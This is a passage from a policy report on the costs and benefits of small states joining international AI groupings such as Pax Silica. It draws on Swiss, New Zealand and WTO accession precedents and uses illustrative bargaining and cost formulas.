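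Even a full return won't restore everything, because SQS, the only Swiss certification body for medical devices, has left the field. It told Eichler and colleagues that rebuilding this part of its business would take at least three years and cost CHF 3–5 million, and that it was unlikely to try. New companies had valued SQS because it was faster and less bureaucratic than its EU counterparts.

### New Zealand after the nuclear-ships dispute

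New Zealand's break with the United States began over visits by warships. New Zealand's Labour government had banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered vessels, but the United States had a policy of never saying whether a ship carried nuclear weapons. In February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*.

Within weeks the United States cut off military intelligence, training and joint exercises, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Zealand military says defense rift with US hurts*. In 1986 it also suspended its promise to defend New Zealand under the ANZUS treaty, which linked the two countries with Australia. New Zealand made its ban law the following year. *Cold War abates*, an entry in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, Te Ara, explains that the Americans feared more important allies, especially Japan, might copy the ban. They may therefore have punished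 New Zealand more severely than its military importance warranted.

There are no cost estimates comparable to the Swiss ones. New Zealand's military chiefs spoke publicly about the damage in October 1986. The Heritage Foundation's *Dealing with Wayward New Zealand* argued a few years later that the country's forces had become less capable because they could not replace American intelligence and training. The foundation, a conservative American think tank, wanted to keep pressure on New Zealand and had an interest in showing that the pressure worked.

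Much of New Zealand's cooperation with its allies survived its serious dispute with the United States, the alliance's leading member. New Zealand stayed in the Five Eyes, though it received less American intelligence, and it continued to train with Australia. The United States did not extend the dispute to trade.

New Zealand's military relationship with the United States recovered slowly and unevenly. New Zealand sent troops to the American-led war in Afghanistan in 2001, but the United States did not let it join a multinational naval exercise off Singapore until August 2005. DefenceTalk's *US Signals Thaw In 20-Year Military Standoff With New Zealand* (2005) said this followed a 20-year freeze, with some exceptions. The International Churchill Society judges that New Zealand spent 25 years "trying to get back roughly to where it started". In 2016, the United States accepted an invitation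 for a warship, the USS *Sampson*, to visit, according to the Wilson Center's *New Zealand's Anti-Nuclear Legislation and the United States in 1985*.

New Zealand never repealed its ban, but it regained most of the cooperation by waiting and by being useful elsewhere. Switzerland negotiated a return on written terms, which was faster but obliged it to follow EU rules.

### What carries over to AI

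Countries that stay outside AI safety cooperation would mostly not face the costs that the Swiss manufacturers did, because those costs came from binding rules on market access. An implant cannot legally be sold in the EU without the right certificate and label. An Estonian or Swiss software company faces no comparable barrier if its government has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. The Network does not approve products, and its advice is voluntary.

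The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets binding conditions for selling AI systems. A Swiss supplier of a high-risk system will need a representative in the EU, much as a Swiss device manufacturer does. But this obligation applies because the supplier is outside the EU, so joining the Network or Pax Silica would not remove it.

Swissmedic's losses are a better guide to what an AI safety institute could lose by staying outside a working group. The institute may also have to reconstruct what members agreed, do more of its own investigations and wait longer for information. It would probably have less extra work today than Swissmedic did, because the Network publishes its methods and has no known shared database like Eudamed. If members built a confidential database of AI incidents or test results, the institute's position would be much closer to Swissmedic's.

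New Zealand's case applies most directly to early access and threat intelligence. No treaty promises a small state either one, so the government or developer that provides them can withdraw them quickly, and the state has no court to appeal to.

Both cases also suggest that membership gives limited protection in a political dispute. Switzerland and New Zealand were already taking part when they lost access, and neither had done its share of the work badly. The EU withheld recognition of safe devices to gain leverage over a broader agreement, and the United States withheld intelligence because of port visits. A small state inside an AI grouping could likewise lose access because of a dispute about trade or defence.

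The Swiss figures are a poor estimate of the costs for most countries outside AI safety cooperation, because Switzerland had to dismantle arrangements that its companies and officials had relied on for almost two decades. A country that has never belonged to the Network may miss future benefits, but it avoids the one-off costs of relabelling, changing certification bodies and replacing a shared database.

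### An illustrative estimate for AI

It is still possible to estimate roughly what one kind of loss would cost. Suppose a country depends on a foreign AI model and fears that the supplier or its government will cut off access. The yearly cost of staying outside a grouping is then:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × (*d* ÷ 365) × *V*

Here *p*₀ is the yearly probability of a cut-off for an outsider, *p*₁ is that probability for a member, *d* is the length of the cut-off in days, and *V* is the yearly value of the output that would stop without the model.

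All the inputs below are illustrative. Take an economy of $250 billion, about the size of New Zealand's, and assume that 0.5% of its output, or $1.25 billion, depends on the model. Assume also that a cut-off lasts 19 days, the time between the American order of June 2026 and the return of Anthropic's Fable 5. One cut-off would then cost:

19 ÷ 365 × $1.25 billion ≈ $65 million

If an outsider faces a 20% chance of a cut-off each year, its expected loss is about $13 million a year. If membership lowers the chance to 15%, the expected loss falls to about $9.8 million, so staying out costs about $3.3 million a year. The table changes one assumption at a time.

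| Changed assumption | Yearly cost of staying out |
|---|---|
| None | $3.3 million |
| Membership leaves the probability at 20% | $0 |
| Membership lowers the probability to 5% | $9.8 million |
| The cut-off lasts 90 days | $15.4 million |
| Other models keep half the dependent output going | $1.6 million |
| Ten times as much output depends on the model | $32.5 million |

Membership's effect on the probability is the most important input and the hardest to estimate. The order of June 2026 treated members and outsiders alike, which suggests no effect, but one event is too little to settle the question. With these inputs, each percentage point that membership takes off the yearly probability is worth about $650,000 a year. A membership costing $2 million a year would have to lower the probability by about three points to pay for itself through this benefit alone.

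Membership might also shorten a cut-off without making it less likely. If members regained access after 12 days while outsiders waited 19, and both faced a 20% chance of a cut-off, staying out would cost about $4.8 million a year. Governments could restore members' access sooner by licensing trusted users first, as the United States did for some American organisations in June.

The formula overstates the loss where people can catch up on work later. A translation agency that works overtime in July may recover most of what it lost in June. The formula understates the loss where the harm doesn't grow steadily with time. A two-day cut-off could be very expensive if attackers broke into a power company during it and the company's defenders needed the missing model.

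It also leaves out costs that an outsider pays every year, whether or not anyone cuts off its access. Swissmedic's extra staff are the clearest example. If staying out forced a government to employ four more specialists at $250,000 each, it would pay another $1 million a year. That would raise the first estimate to about $4.3 million and the zero in the table to $1 million. Lost investment and lost influence over shared rules are also yearly costs, but there is no good basis for putting a number on them.

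### Why the AI adoption gap measures something else

Published estimates of unequal gains from AI are much larger than these figures, but they don't measure the cost of staying outside an AI grouping. In *The Global Impact of AI*, an International Monetary Fund paper, Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Even a tenth of a percentage point of growth would be worth $250 million to a $250 billion economy, more than 75 times the first estimate above.

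In their model, Cerutti and colleagues compare countries by how much of their work AI could affect, how well prepared they are to use it, and what access they have to the technology. A country with many banks and software companies has more to gain than one where most people farm, and joining the Network would not change what people in either country do for a living. They find that better preparation and access would narrow the gap in gains but probably not close it.

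Their measure of preparation is the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which covers 174 economies and does not include membership of any grouping. The index scores digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation (Melina, 2024, *Mapping the World's Readiness for Artificial Intelligence Shows Prospects Diverge*). Two small states, Singapore and Denmark, were among the four highest scorers (Export Finance Australia, *Global — Advanced economies lead the way in AI preparedness*). The IMF published the index in June 2024, before the Network first met and before Pax Silica existed.

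Other studies have the same limitation. *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies* (2025), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, covers 56 economies and 16 industries. It combines the IMF index with a measure of how much each industry relies on knowledge work. The OECD's *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) attributes the weaker prospects of poorer countries to their mix of industries, poor infrastructure, low skills and limited finance. A government could improve the last three without joining an international group, although a group that offered training or loans might help.

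Access is the one part of the IMF model that membership could plausibly affect. If signing the Pax Silica declaration brought a country more chips or more reliable access to foreign models, its companies might adopt AI faster. To measure that effect, researchers would need to compare similar countries before and after one of them joined. Norway has signed and Switzerland has not, so they are a possible pair. But both are rich and well connected, and Norway's growth depends heavily on oil and gas, while Switzerland's depends heavily on finance and pharmaceuticals. Researchers would need several years of data from many more countries to separate the effect of joining from everything else.

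## How joining late changes the terms

A government that stays out of a grouping at first can often join later. By ITIF's count, 18 governments joined Pax Silica between its launch and August 2026. But the terms of entry can change in the meantime. By the time a latecomer seeks to join, the founders have written the rules and may be able to manage without it, while it may have more to lose by staying outside.

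### How founders gain an advantage

Founders can settle a question before the countries it affects most have a vote. On 30 June 1970 the six members of the European Community agreed that their fishing boats should have equal access to one another's waters. The same day they opened membership talks with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway, all of which had much richer fishing grounds. The applicants then had to negotiate exceptions to an existing rule, and won ten years of protection for a narrow strip along their coasts. Norwegians voted against joining in 1972, partly because of fishing.

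Founders also make technical choices that are expensive to change later. Pax Pass, the American-funded system for checking cargo passing through Panama, may be an example. According to Bureaucracy Times, the US State Department named no preferred standard for connecting it to other systems and left bidders to propose one. Countries that connect later will probably have to adapt their customs software to whatever the winning bidder and Panama have chosen.

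As a club grows, outsiders can lose more by staying out. The economist Richard Baldwin explained how this works for trade in *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* (1993). Companies outside a trade bloc are at a disadvantage when they sell into it, so they press their own government to join. Each new member enlarges the bloc, which increases the pressure on governments that had been content to stay out. Austria, Sweden, Finland, Switzerland and Norway all applied to the European Community between 1989 and 1992, while it was removing its internal trade barriers. The end of the Cold War also contributed, by making membership easier for neutral countries.

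Baldwin's argument depends on the club taking something away from outsiders. When a trade bloc grows, importers inside it switch from suppliers outside the bloc to suppliers in other member countries. An outsider loses nothing comparable when the Network admits a member and continues to publish its methods. Pax Silica could cause outsiders a similar loss if chip makers or investors began to favour its members, though nobody has documented this.

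### Joining a club that a country would rather not have

A government may freely join an organisation without expecting to be better off than before the organisation existed, as the political scientist Lloyd Gruber argued in *Ruling the World* (2000). Once the organisation exists, the government can only choose between joining and staying outside. It might have preferred that nobody had formed the organisation, but the founders have removed that option.

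Gruber called the founders' advantage "go-it-alone power". Founders have it when they can gain by cooperating without the outsider and doing so leaves the outsider worse off. They don't need to threaten the outsider, which joins voluntarily because membership limits the damage.

One of Gruber's main examples is the North American Free Trade Agreement. The United States and Canada began their own free-trade agreement in 1989, which gave Canadian companies an advantage in Mexico's largest export market. Mexico then sought an agreement too. In his account, Mexico's leaders preferred the situation before 1989 but could not return to it. He interprets Italy's entry into the European Monetary System in 1979 similarly. France and Germany were ready to link their currencies without Italy, and the Italian government feared being left behind.

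It is hard to know what a government would have wanted if the club had never existed. Mexico's president, Carlos Salinas, was already opening the economy and needed foreign investment, and a treaty with the United States would make his reforms harder for a successor to reverse. He might therefore have wanted one even if Canada had never signed. To confirm Gruber's account, researchers would need records from before the club existed, or at least private advice showing that ministers joined reluctantly.

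No such records are public for Pax Silica. A small state may well have signed because its neighbours did, but it may also have wanted what the grouping promised.

### A formula for the newcomer's share

A simple bargaining formula, based on work that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, shows how delay can weaken a newcomer. Suppose that a club and an outsider can produce something of value together. Each also has a fallback, which is what it gets if the negotiations fail. If they divide the gain from an agreement equally, then:

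outsider's share = outsider's fallback + (joint value − outsider's fallback − club's fallback) ÷ 2

Take a joint value of 100 and fallbacks of 30 for the outsider and 40 for the club. The units are arbitrary. An agreement creates a gain of 30, of which the outsider gets half:

30 + (100 − 30 − 40) ÷ 2 = 45

Now suppose that the outsider waits while the club grows. Its own fallback drops to 15 because more of its partners are inside, and the club's rises to 60 because the club has found other members:

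15 + (100 − 15 − 60) ÷ 2 = 27.5

The outsider loses 17.5 by delaying. Its own weaker fallback accounts for 7.5 of that and the club's stronger one for the other 10, so a country can lose bargaining power even if nothing changes at home. The outsider still gains by joining late, since 27.5 is better than the 15 it would get by staying out. But 27.5 is less than the 30 it could count on at the start, which is the situation Gruber described.

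A latecomer with a scarce asset, such as a rare mineral or a great deal of capital, can do better. The asset raises the joint value to 130. It also improves the country's fallback to 25, because other buyers want it:

25 + (130 − 25 − 60) ÷ 2 = 47.5

| Situation | Joint value | Outsider's fallback | Club's fallback | Outsider gets | Club gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins early | 100 | 30 | 40 | 45 | 55 |
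| Joins late | 100 | 15 | 60 | 27.5 | 72.5 |
| Joins late with a scarce asset | 130 | 25 | 60 | 47.5 | 82.5 |

With these numbers, the latecomer with the asset gets slightly more than it would have got by joining early without one.

The equal split is the weakest assumption. If the club can make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, a latecomer without a scarce asset may get barely more than its fallback of 15. If the club's fallback rose to 90, the two fallbacks would add up to more than the joint value, so no agreement could benefit both sides. A small state trying to join the Network might face this problem, because the existing members may see little to gain from an eleventh member.

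### What latecomers to the World Trade Organization conceded

The World Trade Organization (WTO) is a good test case for these ideas because the obligations of its founders and of later members are public. Most founders had belonged to its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and joined in 1995 or soon after on terms they had negotiated together. Later applicants join on terms "to be agreed" with the existing members. By the end of 2024, 38 had joined this way.

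Any WTO member can join the working party that examines an applicant and ask for lower tariffs or changes to the applicant's laws, but the applicant can't ask for lower tariffs in return. In *Strategic Delaying and Concessions Extraction in Accession Negotiations to the World Trade Organization* (2013), Eric Neumayer argued that members join these working parties to obtain concessions and to hold up competitors.

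Countries that joined the WTO late have accepted lower limits on their tariffs than its original members. According to figures from the WTO's secretariat in the mid-2010s, the average limit was about 14% for later members and about 45% for original ones. These averages exaggerate the difference because many poorer founders set limits far above the tariffs they charge, while the limits of rich founders such as the United States are well below 14%.

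Some newcomers also accepted duties that the general WTO agreements don't contain. Julia Ya Qin's *WTO-Plus Obligations and Their Implications for the World Trade Organization Legal System* (2003) examines these "WTO-plus" obligations, mainly through China's case. When China joined in 2001, it gave up most export taxes and let other members use special measures against its exports for years. Mongolia, a small state that joined in 1997, promised to phase out its export tax on raw cashmere within ten years. WTO rules generally let founders keep such taxes, but Mongolia had to ask the other members for a waiver in 2007 to keep its own for longer.

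To join the World Trade Organization, Tonga, which has about 100,000 people, agreed to keep every tariff at 20% or less. In *Blood on the Floor* (2005), the charity Oxfam called Tonga's terms arguably the worst that any applicant had received. Oxfam was campaigning against such demands, but Tonga's case still shows that being too small to threaten anyone's industries doesn't guarantee lenient treatment.

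Some evidence also suggests that the demands grew over time. Kent Jones argued in *The Political Economy of WTO Accession* (2009) that members learn from each negotiation and treat what one applicant accepted as the starting point for the next. A country that waits may therefore have to start negotiating from concessions that earlier applicants made.

### Who got better terms

Krzysztof Pelc found in *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (2011) that middle-income countries faced the heaviest demands. Exporters in member countries had less to gain from the poorest markets, and the poorest applicants could appeal to the WTO's tradition of asking less of developing countries. In 2012 members set specific figures for part of that tradition, covering the least developed countries, an official UN category that did not include Tonga. These applicants could keep average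 tariff limits of 50% on farm goods and 35% on most other products.

Christina Davis and Meredith Wilf (2017), in *Joining the Club*, found that countries whose foreign policy was close to that of existing members also tended to join sooner. Similarly, all the countries known to have benefited from early access to Anthropic's models were on good terms with the United States.

China's experience seems to contradict the example of the latecomer with a scarce asset. It had an enormous market yet accepted some of the strictest terms, possibly because the members were asking for access to that market and China wanted secure access to theirs in return. An asset strengthens a newcomer's position only if the newcomer can credibly withhold it or offer it to someone else.

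Stricter terms can benefit the country that accepts them. *The Value of Making Commitments Externally* (Tang and Wei 2009) found that joining the GATT or WTO tended to raise incomes only in countries that had gone through demanding accession negotiations. The benefits were greatest for countries with poor governance. *The Divergent Effects of Joining International Organizations* (Allee and Scalera 2012) found a similar pattern for trade. Governments may have used the negotiations to push through reforms that they could not have passed otherwise.

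The comparison with founders is also flawed because the founders had been trading tariff cuts with one another since 1947, and a newcomer benefits from all those cuts at once. Part of what it concedes therefore makes up for concessions the founders had already made. But this can't explain obligations such as Mongolia's, which most founders never accepted.

### New Zealand's nine days

New Zealand's government has published *New Zealand invited to attend Pax Silica Summit as an observer* (2026), a briefing in which its foreign and economic ministries advised ministers on attending the second Pax Silica summit. The table lists the briefing's dates alongside the American restrictions on Anthropic's models.

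| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June | The US government cuts off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 16 June | The State Department informally invites New Zealand to observe the summit |
| 23 June | Officials send their advice to ministers |
| 24 June | Deadline for the ministers' decision |
| 25 June | The summit opens in Washington |
| 30 June | The US government lifts its restrictions |

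The foreign minister, Winston Peters, and the science minister, Penny Simmonds, had about a day to decide. Washington was only partly responsible for the rush, since New Zealand's officials took seven of the nine available days to prepare the advice.

Like every observer, New Zealand could attend only if it endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement, which the organisers had already drafted. The version the Japanese Foreign Ministry published after the summit includes "trusted connectivity" among the things signatories might export together, but the draft attached to New Zealand's briefing does not, so the text was not completely final. It isn't clear who asked for the addition. On their form, ministers could answer yes or no but could not propose changes.

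This resembles the single final offer more than the equal split in the formula. But the concession would have been small, because officials considered the statement "broadly consistent with New Zealand policy". New Zealand already regulated AI mainly through existing laws, and officials recommended accepting. A government planning a strict AI law would have given up more by endorsing the same text.

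In return, New Zealand's ambassador and embassy staff could have attended. The United States had not offered full membership, though officials thought that attending might lead to an invitation. It did for Costa Rica and Chile, which the briefing listed as invited observers. The State Department announced during the summit that both would sign the full declaration that week, according to Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026).

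Access to frontier models was one of the main attractions. Officials expected New Zealand to keep relying on American models, and noted that the US government had just restricted some of them. They hoped to discuss access, including early access, with American officials and companies on the sidelines of the summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) confirms in its report on the second summit that companies took part in some sessions.

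New Zealand probably would not have received a promise. Helberg, who leads Pax Silica for the State Department, did not answer The National's questions about the restrictions on Anthropic. He defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models and said it protected America's partners from attack.

The timing of the invitation also matters for the bargaining formula, because New Zealand's fallback was unusually poor when the ministers had to decide. Fable 5 was unavailable then, but six days after their deadline the United States lifted the restrictions for everyone, including any government that had said no. Nothing suggests that the State Department planned this timing, since the Commerce Department had acted alone. But the episode shows the danger of a government binding itself for the long term because of a loss that may soon end.

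New Zealand's decision is not public. On the released copy of the briefing, neither minister has marked a choice or filled in a date. New Zealand has not joined Pax Silica, and it does not appear to have announced whether it attended the summit or endorsed the statement. The government was willing to turn down American invitations that year. In January it declined to join President Trump's Board of Peace, a body concerned with Gaza, "in its current form", as RNZ (2026) reported. Peters said that several countries had already stepped up and New Zealand would add little. In the formula's terms, he thought New Zealand's joining would barely raise the joint value.

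### What India conceded

India was also missing when the seven founders signed the Pax Silica declaration in December 2025. Gulf News' *Pax Silica* reports that the American ambassador, Sergio Gor, invited it to join in January, and describes India as a possible alternative manufacturing base. India signed in New Delhi in February, during a global AI summit it was hosting.

There is no public sign that India gave up anything to join Pax Silica. Lokmat Times' *As we sign Pax Silica declaration, we say no to weaponised dependency* (2026) reports Helberg's praise for India's decision and the two countries' friendship but mentions no concession. The declaration doesn't seem to have changed for latecomers. The copy the Lithuanian government posted in September 2026 opens with the same words as the founders' text on the Australian government's website.

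India may have made concessions outside Pax Silica in return for entry. It was negotiating trade with the United States during the same period, and its foreign minister attended an American meeting on critical minerals earlier in February. A concession made in those talks might not appear in any Pax Silica document.

Although India joined late, it reached the inner group nine months later as one of the ten governments that signed the San Francisco Declaration. In Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026), Erez Askal, the head of Israel's national AI directorate, called the grouping a "founding alliance", although it included India and two other latecomers. According to The Hitavada's *Ahead of QUAD* (2026), the State Department said the signing turned shared principles into "a working partnership". If the planned working groups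 write detailed rules, India will probably have as much chance as the founders to influence those rules.

India has more than 1.4 billion people, so few small states could expect the same treatment. Qatar, with about three million people, is a closer example. It joined in January and also signed in San Francisco. It could offer energy and capital, and its entry had diplomatic value for the United States. Helberg told Jewish Insider that Israel and Qatar had never before signed the same document under one framework.

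The Emirates, whose population is slightly above this report's limit for a small state, tried to use its early entry to influence the rules. It proposed a system for checking where advanced American chips are and who is using them, according to Middle East AI News. This could reassure American officials who worry about chips reaching China through the Gulf. The Emirates would also benefit if Washington adopted checks that Emirati data centres could easily pass.

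Norway's experience suggests that assets alone may not be enough. GovConExec's *Norway Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative* reported that when Norway joined in May, Helberg pointed to its mineral reserves and its sovereign wealth fund, the world's largest. Yet Norway was not among the ten in November. Qatar also has a large fund but signed four months before Norway, so joining early may have mattered. Two countries are too few to settle this, and it isn't known whether the organisers invited Norway.

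Another latecomer, Kazakhstan, gained a project as it joined. During the June summit, in the same week that Kazakhstan was due to sign, Helberg announced a joint economic security zone there to protect mineral supplies. Kazakhstan, with around 20 million people, is not a small state, but a smaller country might also have such minerals. Costa Rica also signed that week but has no known project of its own.

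So far, late entrants to Pax Silica have not had to accept heavier written duties than the founders, unlike many late entrants to the WTO. The declaration contains no tariffs or enforceable rules to bargain over. Founders and late entrants differ in who attends the smaller meetings and who gets a project. Both differences could become more important if the working groups agree on common standards, because later signatories might then have to accept those standards unchanged.

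### What a government can learn by waiting

Waiting also has advantages. A new group may achieve nothing, or its first members may discover its burdens only after joining. Pax Silica's funding and working groups were still unsettled in late 2026. Bureaucracy Times reports that a Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica. If the department publishes one, countries that have not joined can read it before deciding.

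They can also learn from the Philippines, where more than 70 organisations have formed a network to oppose Pax Silica, according to Maxwell. Critics fear that the planned industrial zone will displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people and strain local water and electricity supplies. The government estimates that the zone could use up to 90 million litres of water a day. A government considering a similar project now knows to ask about water and land rights before signing.

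Whether waiting is better than joining early depends on what the government would save if the club failed and what it would lose if the club succeeded. Suppose that joining costs 8, which the government can't recover. If the club succeeds, membership is worth 30 to a country that joined early and 20 to one that joined late. If the club fails, membership is worth nothing. A country that waits will join only if the club succeeds.

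With a 40% chance of success, the expected results are:

joining now: 0.4 × 30 − 8 = 4

waiting: 0.4 × (20 − 8) = 4.8

Waiting is slightly better, even though the latecomer gets a third less from a successful club. With a 70% chance of success, however, joining now is worth 13 and waiting is worth 8.4. The two choices are equally good when the chance is about 44%.

These numbers are invented, but they show which facts a government should look for. The case for joining early is stronger when joining requires little and is easy to reverse. Signing a non-binding declaration may require little in itself, and a country can stop attending meetings without breaking a treaty, though it might annoy its partners. Hiring specialists or changing a law is harder to undo. The case also depends on whether early members get better terms. As far as the public record shows, a country that signed the Pax Silica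 declaration in June accepted the same text as one that signed in January, so waiting those five months seems to have made little difference to its formal terms.

The calculation assumes that the club will still admit the country later. Pax Silica still accepts new members, but the Network has admitted nobody since its launch. A small state that decided in 2024 to watch the Network for two years is still outside. Australia joined before it had an AI safety institute. Waiting was therefore much riskier with the Network, although a government could hardly have known that in 2024.

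An outsider also learns only what members publish, which may leave out the information it most needs. Observing can be a cheap way to find out more. New Zealand's officials argued that attending one summit would give the government "a clearer view of the direction of travel" and could be done within existing budgets. They warned that further involvement would probably mean taking staff or money from other work.

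## The price of joining and the case for staying outside

Neither the Network nor Pax Silica is known to charge a membership fee. Members contribute officials' time, make policy commitments, and take on some risk from the leading member's decisions and from China's reaction.

### What members pay

The time spent on international AI cooperation burdens small governments most, because the same few people often cover every meeting. When the United States invited New Zealand to observe the June summit, two ministries worked on the reply. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade recommended sending the advice to the holders of eight ministerial posts, in addition to the two ministers who had to decide. The ministry called Pax Silica "one of many tech-related multi-country groupings recently proposed by the US".

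The five working groups that ten members proposed in San Francisco would add regular work. If, for illustration, each group took a third of one official's time and each official cost $250,000 a year, a country would need about 1.7 officials, at roughly $420,000 a year. That cost would be negligible for the United States, but a small ministry might have to drop its work on AI in schools or hospitals.

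Members also expose themselves to decisions made in Washington. The US government withdrew its diffusion rule four months after issuing it, and its June order on Anthropic's models treated allies like everyone else. US policy on China is no more predictable. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reported that Helberg, at a briefing on Pax Silica, defended the decision to let Nvidia sell some AI chips to China. A small state that had given up Chinese customers to prove itself a trusted partner might then see American companies sell to them.

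Membership can also draw a government into an argument it would rather avoid. According to the Italian news site Startmag, Helberg promotes "innovation sovereignty" and thinks the "digital sovereignty" that some UN forums favour could lead to "synchronized mediocrity". Small states have more reason than large ones to value the UN, because each has one vote in the General Assembly, the same as the United States.

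Jewish Insider reported that one aim of Pax Silica is to reduce the world's dependence on China, so China could object to it. China has punished small states over other disputes. It froze political relations with Norway for six years after the Nobel committee in Oslo gave the 2010 Peace Prize to the dissident Liu Xiaobo. In 2021 Lithuania let Taiwan open an office under the name "Taiwanese" instead of the usual "Taipei". China then blocked most Lithuanian goods and pressed multinational companies to stop using Lithuanian parts.

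Lithuania's exports to China fell by more than half the next year, but they had made up only about 1% of its total exports. New Zealand, which sends about a quarter of its goods exports to China, has much more to lose. China isn't known to have punished a small state for signing the Pax Silica declaration. Norway has signed it and Lithuania plans to, despite their earlier experiences with China.

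### Whether the AI Opportunity Statement rules out mandatory testing

The AI Opportunity Statement is the clearest policy commitment that the United States has asked Pax Silica observers to make. The signatories set out three shared priorities in about a page. The table uses the final text from the Japanese Foreign Ministry.

| Priority | What signatories say they will do | Likely effect on a mandatory testing law |
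|---|---|---|
| Regulation | "Support" policies that advance innovation and "aim to champion" a pro-growth environment | Doesn't forbid the law, but gives opponents a text to quote |
| Cooperation | "Plan" joint research on energy, minerals and chips, and "explore" exporting AI products together | None |
| Private industry | "Endeavor" to ease cross-border investment and "intend" to expand access to computing power | None directly, though opponents could say that tests deter investors |

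*US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarised the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. That fairly describes the tone, but the statement never mentions strict regulation, mandatory tests or safety standards. It also supports "secure and trusted" AI, so a government could argue that tests serve the statement's own aims.

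Suppose that Norway signed the statement and then required an independent team to test every new frontier model before its developer could sell it there. No court could strike down the law because of the statement, and no other signatory could claim compensation. A developer could quote the statement when lobbying against the law. It could also decline to sell the model in Norway, a small market, but it could do that even if Norway had not signed.

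Other signatories have behaved as if the statement left them free to regulate. According to Middle East AI News, all Pax Silica members signed it at the June summit, and Estonia and Bahrain endorsed it too. Three months later the leaders of Norway, Finland, Singapore and Estonia, along with Bahrain's foreign minister, called for mandatory testing of frontier models. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration although it already had a binding AI law. A government may still have shelved a testing rule to stay on good terms with Washington, and it would have had no reason to announce this.

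Binding agreements restrict small states much more. EU members generally can't add their own requirements for AI systems to those in the AI Act, so Estonia would have to win support in Brussels for a stricter rule. Trade agreements can go further. In October 2025 Malaysia, a larger country, promised the United States it would match some American trade restrictions imposed on security grounds, and China objected.

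### The case for staying outside

A government that stays outside can argue that it gives up very little, since membership protected nobody from the June order and much of the Network's work is free. If the benefits are this uncertain, joining may not be worthwhile even if it requires little.

Neutral states have a further reason for caution. Under the law of neutrality, which applies in wartime, the Hague Convention of 1907 allows a neutral state to let its companies sell weapons to countries at war, but it must apply any restrictions equally to both sides. Pax Silica contains no promise of military help, so Switzerland could probably sign without breaking this law. But neutrality also depends on whether other countries believe in it. If the United States and China went to war over Taiwan, China might not regard Switzerland as neutral if it had spent years working with the American side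 to protect chip supplies.

Switzerland also benefits from being an acceptable host for both sides. The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva. Joining Pax Silica doesn't necessarily prevent a country from hosting, though, since India signed the declaration during the global AI summit it held in February. Neutral countries inside the EU, such as Austria and Ireland, are already indirectly linked to Pax Silica through the EU's signature.

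Many small states prefer hedging, which means keeping useful ties with rival powers so that a break with one of them does less damage. Singapore, a classic example, gives the US Navy access to its bases but trades more with China than with any other country. Yet Singapore helped found Pax Silica, so hedging doesn't require staying outside. A country can join one side's grouping while avoiding commitments that would force it to break with the other.

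Doubts about the leading member are a good reason to choose agreements that are easy to leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) argues that governments are likely to want a way out because their views of AI's risks and benefits can change quickly, and recommends that a treaty limiting the computing power used to train AI allow withdrawal at four months' notice. A country can leave Pax Silica more easily because the declaration binds nobody, but this also means the United States can abandon its promises as easily as Costa Rica can.

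Pax Silica may still outlast the current US administration. Bean considers Pax Silica's projects largely consistent with the security and economic goals of both US parties. A future president could keep the projects but change who benefits from them.

Staying outside is less useful for protecting a country's freedom to regulate. Canada has not joined Pax Silica, but in June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks over its tax on digital companies, and Canada cancelled the tax two days later. New Zealand had dropped its planned digital tax the month before, after the United States threatened tariffs against countries with such taxes. Both countries were open to this pressure because they depend on trade with the United States, and a government can't end that dependence by declining an invitation to join.

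### What small-state theory adds

Robert Keohane's *Lilliputians' Dilemmas* (1969) makes an influential argument for joining. Keohane classified states by how much their leaders think they can affect international politics. Leaders of the smallest powers believe their country can never have much effect alone or in a small group. Somewhat stronger states can't do much alone but can have an effect through an alliance or an international organisation. In Keohane's account, this helps explain why weaker states value international organisations, where they can work together to shape what others consider acceptable. A small state that stays outside gives up one of its few ways to influence the rules.

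The argument supports joining some groupings more than others. Robert Rothstein, whose book on alliances and small powers was among those Keohane reviewed, thought small powers should prefer alliances with many members to an unequal partnership with one great power. Pax Silica has 25 signatories, but Bean calls it a "hub-and-spoke model", and in practice it may be closer to the kind of partnership Rothstein advised against.

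Baldur Thorhallsson, a political scientist at the University of Iceland, developed a theory of "shelter". He argues that small states need a larger state or an organisation to help them reduce risks before a crisis, absorb the shock during it and recover afterwards. But accepting shelter may give the protector influence over the small state's policies.

Thorhallsson's own country, Iceland, shows how shelter can fail, because its military alliance did not protect it from a financial crisis. When Iceland's banks collapsed in October 2008, the US Federal Reserve had already offered emergency dollars to Denmark, Norway and Sweden, but it refused Iceland, although Iceland was a NATO member. Iceland eventually got loans from the International Monetary Fund and its Nordic neighbours, on strict conditions.

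In AI, shelter could mean early test results before an attack, warnings during it and technical help afterwards. Pax Silica promises none of these. In June 2026, the shock came from the United States, the country that was supposed to provide shelter. The theory supports finding partners, but also suggests having more than one.

On present evidence, most small states would do best to join selectively. They can endorse non-binding texts that match their existing policies and save their staff for the few groups that produce something they need. Finland has little reason to refuse a declaration that requires almost nothing of it. Switzerland's neutrality and New Zealand's trade with China give those countries a stronger case for refusing.

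### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Norway and Finland have signed the Pax Silica declaration, but they also lead their own effort. On 21 September 2026, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, published the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. According to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), 22 leaders from 20 countries supported it at its launch. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission.

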